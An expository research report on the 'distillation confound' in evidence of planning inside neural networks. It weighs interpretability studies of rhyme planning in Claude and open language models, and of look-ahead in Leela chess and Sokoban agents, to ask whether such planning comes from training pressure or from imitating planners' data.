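# The distillation confound in evidence of planning inside language models

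## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it complete the rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote any of the second line, it had already activated a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end that line.

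A language model may show planning only because it learned from text written by people who plan. This possibility is the distillation confound. Poets, for example, often choose a rhyme before they write the words that lead up to it, and Claude learned from a great deal of human writing. The confound weakens any argument that the pressure of training produced the planning because nobody built a planner.

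### How a language model learns and how it writes

Training starts from text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that did come next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T the total is

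loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T.

After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered this number, which includes no term that rewards having a plan.

The same network generates text in a loop. It gives probabilities for the next token, software picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. In training, the next token is always the one in the document, whatever the network predicted, so the network's output becomes part of its input only during generation.

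The model can still take into account what lies beyond the next token, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* tries to clear up confusion on this point. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the Anthropic researchers gave the example of a model that is asked what to call someone who studies the stars and answers "An astronomer". A network can confidently predict "An" over "A" only if some part of it already represents that the following word will start with a vowel. So a loss on single tokens rewards at least a little look-ahead.

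*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) takes the argument further. It cites a theoretical equivalence between next-token prediction and the modelling of whole sequences, and concludes that next-token training in effect trains a model to plan at the level of the sequence. Part of the reason is that the product of the next-token probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss on tokens raises the probability of entire documents. But these documents come from the training corpus, which the same paper describes as natural language produced by humans. Training therefore does put pressure on the model at the level of the sequence, but the pressure is to match what people who plan have written. For text, it is hard even in theory to separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of the data's human source.

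As the network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. Researchers can read these activations and can also overwrite them to see how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues tested the "rabbit" representation this way. When they suppressed it at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

### Where planning could come from

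Distillation means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gets the teacher's answers but not the steps that produced them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites a chess network as a reason to look for planning in language models. That network's teacher was a search program that tries out sequences of future moves and compares the results. Though few people would call it distillation, ordinary text training works in a similar way, with human writers as the teachers. Human writers also plan, and *What's the plan?* (2026) cites research on language production which found that people use various strategies to plan ahead for the words they say. Many models have also learned from text that other models wrote, so there can be several teachers in a row.

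Derek Shiller, a philosophy researcher at Rethink Priorities, observed in an early LessWrong post about GPT-3 and GPT-4 that people don't approach writing one word at a time. They start from a rough idea and their words follow a plan, so one might expect a very good predictor of those words to need to think ahead too. Shiller doubted that the models of the time did so, and thought that correlations in the text might be enough. After the rhyme result, Shiller asked whether the mechanism was specific to poetry, given how much poetry is in the training set (*All of derek shiller's Comments + Replies*). Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the rhyme study, guessed that such planning is much more general because it is useful in so many places. In Python, for instance, a function's header can state what type of value the function returns before any of its body exists. Jermyn's guess about how widespread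 planning is seems sensible, but it doesn't settle where the planning comes from, since people who write Python also know roughly what a function will return before they write it.

A model can learn to reproduce a teacher's outputs without learning the teacher's method, though. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of its research, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give the answer. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the sums internally without any such hints. Some of what a network does internally has no counterpart in how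 its teachers worked, so pointing out that humans wrote the data is not enough to dismiss a claim about training pressure.

Reinforcement learning does not give the system answers to copy. The system acts, a rule or another program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a network learned a game this way from random starting weights, with no recorded games and no search program used in training, its planning could not come from a planner's example. Language models rarely meet these conditions, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a base model, which has already been trained on text. The reward further shapes the model's behaviour but does not rule out the text as a source of its planning.

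A confound is a second difference that could explain the same result. If a gardener fertilises only the sunny bed and that bed grows faster, the cause could be the sun rather than the fertiliser. With language models, the same training that puts pressure on a network to look ahead also exposes it to the work of planners. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which is good reason to think that planning is common. But if all 23 learned from human text, they share both possible causes, and adding more such models would not show which one is responsible. Separating the causes requires training a network with one present and the other absent.

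### Three claims that are easy to run together

The existence claim is that a model has a plan representation, which is a set of activations that encode something the model will output later and help cause that output.

The origin claim is that this planning arose from optimization pressure alone. That means training on a loss or reward that favours looking ahead, with no planner-made data anywhere in the training. Data counts as planner-made if a person, a search program or another model looked ahead when producing it. Excluding all such data is a strict standard that hardly any commercial language model could meet.

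The autonomy claim is that the model's planning goes beyond that of whoever produced its training data. For example, the model might look further ahead than they did, or plan where they improvised.

A hypothetical poet writes ten thousand couplets, always choosing the closing rhyme first and never thinking more than one line ahead. Someone trains a small network only on these couplets. At the line break, a representation of the closing word is active in the network, and suppressing it produces a different line with a different ending. The existence claim is true of this network. The origin claim is false because a planner wrote every couplet in the training data, and the autonomy claim is also false because the network's lookahead is one line, the same as the poet's.

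Suppose that the network settles the rhymes of the next three couplets in advance. The autonomy claim would then be true, but the origin claim would still be false. Planning far ahead therefore does not prove the origin claim, although it would make simple copying a less plausible explanation.

Readers can easily slip from the claim that a model plans to a claim about the origin of that planning. Anthropic introduces its findings with the remark that models "learn their own strategies to solve problems" during training. This is a fair contrast with programming by hand, but next to the rhyme result it can easily be read as an origin claim. The rhyme experiments, in which researchers intervened on a finished model and compared outputs, did not test such a claim. Anthropic also reports that its researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan. Finding the opposite makes the existence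 claim more believable, but it has no bearing on where the planning came from.

### Why the origin matters

For many purposes, it doesn't matter where a model's planning came from. Someone deciding whether a deployed model plans, perhaps to monitor what it is about to write, needs only the existence claim, because a plan learned through imitation steers the output just as well as any other.

The origin matters to people who want to predict what is inside systems that nobody has built yet. One way to make such predictions is with selection theorems, a term from John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of internal structure a selection process, such as natural selection, market competition or machine-learning training, will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth's stock example is the coherence theorems, according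 to which any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Planning inside networks bears on two of the questions the post leaves for future theorems: whether an agent searches within its own model of the world, and whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture.

A more recent theorem shows what can be proved. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and whose success rate on each such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, they show, one can reconstruct the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

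√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the choices of an agent competent at goals of depth 51 determine the probability to within about 0.11, and at depth 501 to within about 0.03. The method is to give the agent either-or goals, such as committing to an action succeeding "at most k times" or "more than k times" in a hundred attempts. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent switches from one option to the other when k is near 30, so the switching point provides an estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no such reconstruction is possible for agents that optimize only the immediate next outcome.

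Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, acts deterministically and meets its standard on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three assumptions. The central step concerns a bet between two exclusive outcomes. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.8, an agent whose success rate is 3% below the best achievable rate can bet on the other outcome at most 4% of the time. An agent with low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best possible result, must therefore carry in its internal state whatever information separates good bets from bad ones. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

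Both theorems show that a competent agent must carry predictive information about its world, but not that it uses that information to plan. They also hold regardless of how the agent was trained, so a sufficiently competent imitator would fall under the result of Richens and colleagues. Ordinary text training fits the theorems' setting poorly because the network's output has no effect on what it sees next. The stronger conjecture that optimizing for distant outcomes tends to produce planning still needs evidence.

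Wentworth recommends checking selection theorems against real systems, but a network trained on data from planners is a poor test case. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a network would show planning nine times in ten if the conjecture were true and eight times in ten if it were false. Finding planning in it would then multiply the odds on the conjecture by only 9/8. For a network trained without such data, the figures might be nine in ten and one in ten, and the same finding would multiply the odds by nine.

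After the precedent from game-playing networks, this report makes four checks. The first is whether a language model holds a plan and uses it. The second is whether a model that only predicts a planner's words could look the same. The third covers training experiments that separate the effect of planned data from the effect of training pressure. The fourth covers reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models write out before an answer, and how much of such working the base model had already seen.

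## The precedent in chess and Sokoban networks

Evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network appeared in 2024, a year before the evidence from rhyming couplets. The origin of the network's look-ahead is easier to discuss than that of a rhyme, because the network's training data came from a known program rather than millions of unknown writers.

### How a chess network learns from search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe its two parts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move, plus a value, which is a single number that estimates how the game will end (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-coded search procedure, uses this network to look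 ahead.

To choose a move, the search runs many simulations from the current position, each following one path down a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the path, it prefers moves that the network rates as probable, that have few visits so far, and that led to high values in earlier simulations. Moves that keep leading to high values collect more visits. After the simulations, the search converts the visit counts at the current position into a probability distribution over moves, π, and picks its move from that.

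The network then learns to produce π without the search. For each position in a finished game, training lowers

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the language-model loss in a slightly more general form: the target is a spread of probabilities over moves, where a language model has the one token that came next. The improved network guides the search in later games, and the results of those searches train the network again. AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of the game, and after four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016.

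Suppose the network on its own gives a queen sacrifice 10% and a quiet rook move 90%. The first simulations mostly follow the rook move, but a few try the sacrifice and reach winning positions a few moves later. This raises the sacrifice's average value, so the search sends more simulations that way. After 800 simulations, the sacrifice has 600 visits and the rook move has 200, so the target is 75% for the sacrifice and 25% for the rook move. The middle term of the loss is about 1.75 with the network's original numbers, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network matched the target exactly. Training therefore pushes the network towards the sacrifice. The target contains only the two percentages, with no record of the simulations that produced them.

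A planner generated these targets, although no human games went into them. Even the value target, z, which is only the result of a game, depends on the planner, because the search chose the moves for both sides.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of its network that proposes moves, without the search, to see whether it looks ahead within a single pass. The network plays well even without search. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of the same kind, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes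 a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer and researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

Much of chess needs no look-ahead, because familiar patterns often suggest a good move. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions where patterns would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and removed any in which a far smaller network (390,000 parameters) gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's winning moves. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the remaining lines were close to forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. The paper counts each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is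 the third.

For patching, each puzzle also needed a slightly altered board, with a pawn added or removed or one other piece moved. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that ruined the winning move in Leela's estimation but left the small network's output almost unchanged. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered board into Leela's run on the original board, and measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. (The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).)

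In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The square that differed between the boards and the square where the first move lands were bound to matter. Apart from these two and the third-move square, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. So in the example, the choice of the knight move depends heavily on what the network stores at h4, a square the rook has not yet reached.

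Jenner and colleagues next traced how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads, which compute a weight for every pair of positions that sets how much flows from one to the other. Patching one head, number 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), had a much larger effect than patching any other. This head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

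Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, with some linking squares a knight's move apart and others linking squares a rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads that matched the piece about to land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking heads for the wrong piece had little effect. This fits a process in which the network computes what a rook on h4 would attack and then passes the result back to the decision about the knight.

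A probe trained to find the third move's square from Leela's activations was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. The test used only puzzles that Leela had already solved and whose lines were nearly forced, and accuracy would surely be lower in ordinary play.

This is strong evidence for the existence claim in hard tactical positions, but weaker evidence elsewhere. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects shrink when the reply lands on a different square. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

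Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles that allow for an alternative line. Damaging the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy dropped with distance, but even for the seventh move it was low but still above that for a random network. The mechanism varied considerably with the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square, while no single head mattered much in puzzles whose first three moves all landed on different squares. Leela's look-ahead seems to be more a set of partly specialised mechanisms than one general routine.

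A look-ahead mechanism doesn't guarantee that the output follows it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. All three of Jenner and colleagues' signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles. The late layers favoured safe play, and steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

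### What Leela's training leaves open

According to an appendix to the paper by Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers trained this network with supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers, rather than in AlphaZero's loop of self-play. The answers were search results from an earlier model, so this is distillation in the ordinary sense. Sandmann and colleagues specify that the target for the move probabilities was the share of the search's visits that each move received. Jenner and colleagues note that the objective is similar to AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's network also learns to match the result of a search.

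The word "learned" in the paper's title is fair because the training data contained the results of search but not the search tree. The training targets didn't specify that the network should store a future move on the square where the piece will land, or that a head in layer 12 should carry information back from there. The network had to learn its own way to approximate, in fifteen layers, the results that the search had reached by trying out continuations.

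But every target already contained the results of look-ahead. In the invented position, the 75% target reflects the fact that this sacrifice works on this board. A network trained only on wins and losses would get no signal until the end of the game, perhaps forty moves later, and training would have to determine which of those moves contributed to the result. Look-ahead may be learnable only from targets made by search. The original confound is that Leela was both under pressure to play well and trained on targets made by look-ahead, and experiments on the finished network can't show whether the pressure alone would have been enough.

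The difficulty of chess, rather than the search that supplied Leela's training targets, probably explains the form of the network's look-ahead, since the network never saw the search's own steps. An oracle that simply knew the answer to every chess position could supply much the same targets without looking ahead, and a network trained on them would face the same task and might well develop the same mechanism. This doesn't support the origin claim, though, because nobody has such an oracle for chess and Leela's targets came from a planner.

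The follow-up studies don't separate the two causes either. Cruz found look-ahead of seven moves, which is modest for a tree search in a forcing line, so it gives no reason to think that the network looks further ahead than its teacher. Sandmann and colleagues report that in the puzzles with lost solutions, the training target would have put almost all of its weight on the winning move, so the network's errors there don't come from its teacher. The same finding confirms that search supplied good answers in exactly the positions where look-ahead helps. All three studies examine one trained network, and none trains a second one without search results for comparison. Language models have the same problem, although human text records planning much less directly than visit counts do.

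### A Sokoban agent with no search to copy

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned this game from reward alone. "Model-free" means that the network was not given a model of the game in which to try out moves before making them.

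The agent played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. It trained for 250 million steps on computer-generated levels, then solved 97.3% of new levels. Its training included no recorded solutions, search results or human games, as the origin claim requires.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for such plans, they first defined two facts about the future of each square on the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Either can also be "never". They then trained small probes to read these facts from the network's memory, which has 32 numbers for each square.

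They scored the probes with the F1 measure, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. For box pushes, a probe given only one square's 32 numbers in the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given only the contents of the same square on the board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the other. That comparison is a little unfair, because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about where boxes will go. Probes given a 3-by-3 patch scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the memory and 0.40 to 0.42 on the board, so most of the gap remained.

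Together, the predicted pushes across the board form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes they change. In one level, the first route ran down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few rounds later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. Bush and colleagues interpret such cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. This evidence is weaker than the probe scores because it comes from inspecting examples.

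To test whether the plans influence the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with a shortcut in the agent's own path and 200 with one in a box's path, then repeated everything with vectors from random probes of similar size.

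| Layer of the memory | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baselines were surprisingly high and varied widely between probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The layer 1 box result is therefore only moderately convincing, but the layer 3 result is hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan. Bush and colleagues also built levels that the agent could solve only if it first stood still for a few steps, which gave it extra rounds of computation. Adding the right plan vectors let it solve many of these levels without waiting.

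The benefit of waiting is evidence of planning, since the board doesn't change while the agent stands still. During five such "thinking steps", the plan the probes decoded became steadily more accurate, and the agent went on to solve more levels. This benefit appeared early in training, during the same period that the plans became readable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, independently trained a similar agent and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also tested interventions on standard hard levels, which are a tougher setting than handmade levels. Editing the plan for a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when success with any of the possible alternative directions counted.

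The most telling observation by Taufeeque and colleagues is that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these circles. The agent's plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved faster during it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had evidently learned to circle to gain time for computation, and it had no example to copy. Circling increases the reward only because further computation improves the plan, so the reward must have produced the habit.

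In 2024 it was less clear whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the best. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not. They found no representation of how good each competing plan was, and the thinking time the agent needed on a level did not track how much work A*, a classical search algorithm, had to do on it.

A later paper from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), revised this account by examining the network's weights. It found that the network stores its plan in individual channels of its memory, where a high number at a square means roughly "a box here will go right". Small filters extend each path one square at a time, from the boxes and from the targets. Obstacles put negative numbers into the channels, and the same filters carry these back along the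 path, erasing it, which works as a form of backtracking. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 remaining channels, and by 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Strengthening the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls). Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of filters and the same competition between routes.

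The 2025 paper calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That label depends on treating a path's strength as an estimate of its value, but the two don't match exactly. For example, the numbers in the channels don't reflect a path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The agent still tends to choose shorter paths because they connect to their target sooner. A reader can doubt the label and still accept the account of how the agent builds and revises its plans.

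### What still helped the agent

The Sokoban agent had no planner to imitate, but its architecture suits planning. It passes information through its three layers three times before each move, so it can improve a plan in stages. Its memory is a grid with the same layout as the board, and its filters connect neighbouring squares. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so extending a route by one step is a natural operation for such a network to learn. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this structure makes the agent particularly well suited to the game.

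Bush and colleagues tested how much depended on the repeated passes. An agent with nine layers and a single pass per move solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve a further 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels. An agent with one layer and nine passes solved 84.9%, and the thinking steps added only 0.8%. The researchers could read both agents' plans and alter them to steer the agents. They could do the same with a plainer network that had 24 blocks of layers and no memory from one move to the next, although they describe that evidence as preliminary. Planning in Sokoban evidently doesn't need repeated passes within a move, or even a memory.

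All of these networks, however, keep their activations in a grid that matches the squares of the board. So does the agent that Bush and colleagues trained on a simplified Pac-Man. Using probes, they could read out which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, but their original probe target, which covered the whole rest of the game, had shown little. They ran no interventions on this agent, and they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

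The reward also helped, and few tasks favor planning as strongly as Sokoban. The agent gets a point for each box on a target, so it receives feedback long before it finishes a level, and hasty moves do so much harm that looking ahead improves its results early in training.

Even with these advantages, the Sokoban work shows, as the chess work could not, that reward can produce planning in a network that has never had a planner's output to learn from, and that about 1.3 million parameters are enough. The origin claim therefore holds for this agent. The result also makes it more plausible that pressure contributed to Leela's look-ahead, but Leela is a transformer with no repeated passes, and it plays against an opponent. None of these studies includes the matching case, which would be a network of Leela's design that learned from wins and losses alone, with no search at any stage.

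## First check: does the model hold a plan and use it?

On a game board, researchers know to look for a plan at places such as a square that the rook has not reached or a tile that the box will cross. But when a model is about to write a line of text, it has no activations yet for the words of that line, so any plan must be at positions it has already processed, such as the last word of the previous line or the line break after it.

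### Reading a plan and changing it

Given the opening line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model adds a second line ending in "night". To look for a plan, a researcher first trains a probe on many couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the model's activations at the line break. If the probe also succeeds on new couplets, those activations contain information about the rhyme before the second line begins.

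The researcher then changes that information, by patching in activations from a run whose opening line ended in a word such as "fear", or by adding a vector that steers the model towards that rhyme. If the model's line now ends in a word like "appear", the activations at the line break helped to cause the ending. Finally, the researcher compares the words between the line break and the ending with those in the original line. If the model plans, these words should have changed too, and should lead to "appear" better than the old ones did.

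In many of these experiments, researchers change features instead of whole activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept, such as "rabbit" or words that rhyme with "night". Researchers train a second network to find features, and can then strengthen, weaken or switch off individual ones. The second network can miss features, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

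A probe that can predict a model's later output is, on its own, weak evidence that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task needs no planning because each number follows from the one before.

In a less artificial case, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose (F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer). They then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal less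 than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. A plan spread over several tokens could survive this replacement, so the result doesn't rule out planning. But it shows that a decent probe score can come from information that has little effect on the output.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause the model to output a particular word or concept more than one token later, which is forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word, which is backward planning. The first condition alone is not quite enough. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" in any case, so the representation did not shape the context before "Austin".

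### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The couplet about the carrot is still the fullest example of a model both holding a plan and using it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the model's features. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

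The researchers then went through the tokens one at a time, pushing the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and pushing up a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The words leading up to the last word of the line also changed. In the original line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the "rabbit" features at the line break also activated features for comparisons, which promote the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The grammar changed to suit the new ending, which doesn't need "like" because hunger can be a habit.

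Lindsey and colleagues injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The lines themselves are better evidence of backward planning than this percentage, which counts only endings. After an opening line that ended in "delight", the "green" injection produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The couplet no longer rhymes, but the line reads naturally up to its last word.

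Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed plans in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without a plan. The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans its rhymes, but not that it always does. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are private.

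### Choosing "a" or "an" for a word still to come

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that is easier than rhyming for smaller models, completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". As with "An astronomer", the right article in "an accountant" depends on the noun that follows. They built 458 such prompts, 105 of which called for "an", and tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

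The two smallest models always chose "a". Among larger models, the share of "an" cases answered correctly rose with size and exceeded 80% at 14 billion parameters. In a similar task, models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number ("There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there"). Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they were failing to use the answer early enough to choose the right verb.

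Hanna and Ameisen found that in models of all sizes, some features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where a model had answered correctly, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely where it had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a", which suggests that the models write "a" by default and need the planned noun only to write "an".

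A more mundane explanation is that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers strengthened the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so that part must pass through other features in between, including some for saying "a" or "an". A second objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". That's reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection for the a/an results.

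*What's the plan?* found the same kind of effect in question answering. Steering a model at the end of a question from one answer towards another, for example from "eye" to "heart", shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the right direction across all 23 models tested. Asked how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost, a steered Gemma-3-27B wrote "is" in 93% of cases and answered "1" in 58%. As a control, the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering had evidently changed the planned number, and the verb followed from it. The effect was unusually strong on this prompt, however, and over the whole test set steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

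Results in other languages are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features when Qwen-3 had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time. Chinese requires a particular measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Across ten Chinese sentences, swapping the features that represented the planned nouns produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with common tasks. All these plans extend only a token or two ahead, while a planned rhyme has to be maintained for a whole line.

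### Couplets in open models

For *What's the plan?*, Claude wrote 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. The researchers used 85 of them to calculate steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from the sound of "brick" to the sound of "rain", they computed

v = 1.5 × (mean activations on "rain" lines − mean activations on "brick" lines)

and added v to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the opening line or the line break. Then they let the model write. Gemma-2-9B had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". With steering at the last word, nearly all of the 23 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly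 anyway.

To test backward planning, the researchers took the finished second lines, deleted the opening line and the last word, and had the model fill in the missing word. One prompt was "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that it came from a poem. If the model supplies a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. The chance level was the average rate at which the models produced rhymes from the other nine families. All the models exceeded that rate, and lines written under steering predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted the original one.

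A model could do well on this regeneration measure without planning. An opening line that ends in "fright" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "night" easy to guess. The steered version avoids much of this problem because the opening line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But a steering vector averaged over 85 lines could still encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

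Hanna and Ameisen judged Qwen-3, a model family that *What's the plan?* also tested, much less favourably. They used 985 opening lines, for which the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed properly about 60% of the time. At the end of the opening line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they passed the test for forward planning.

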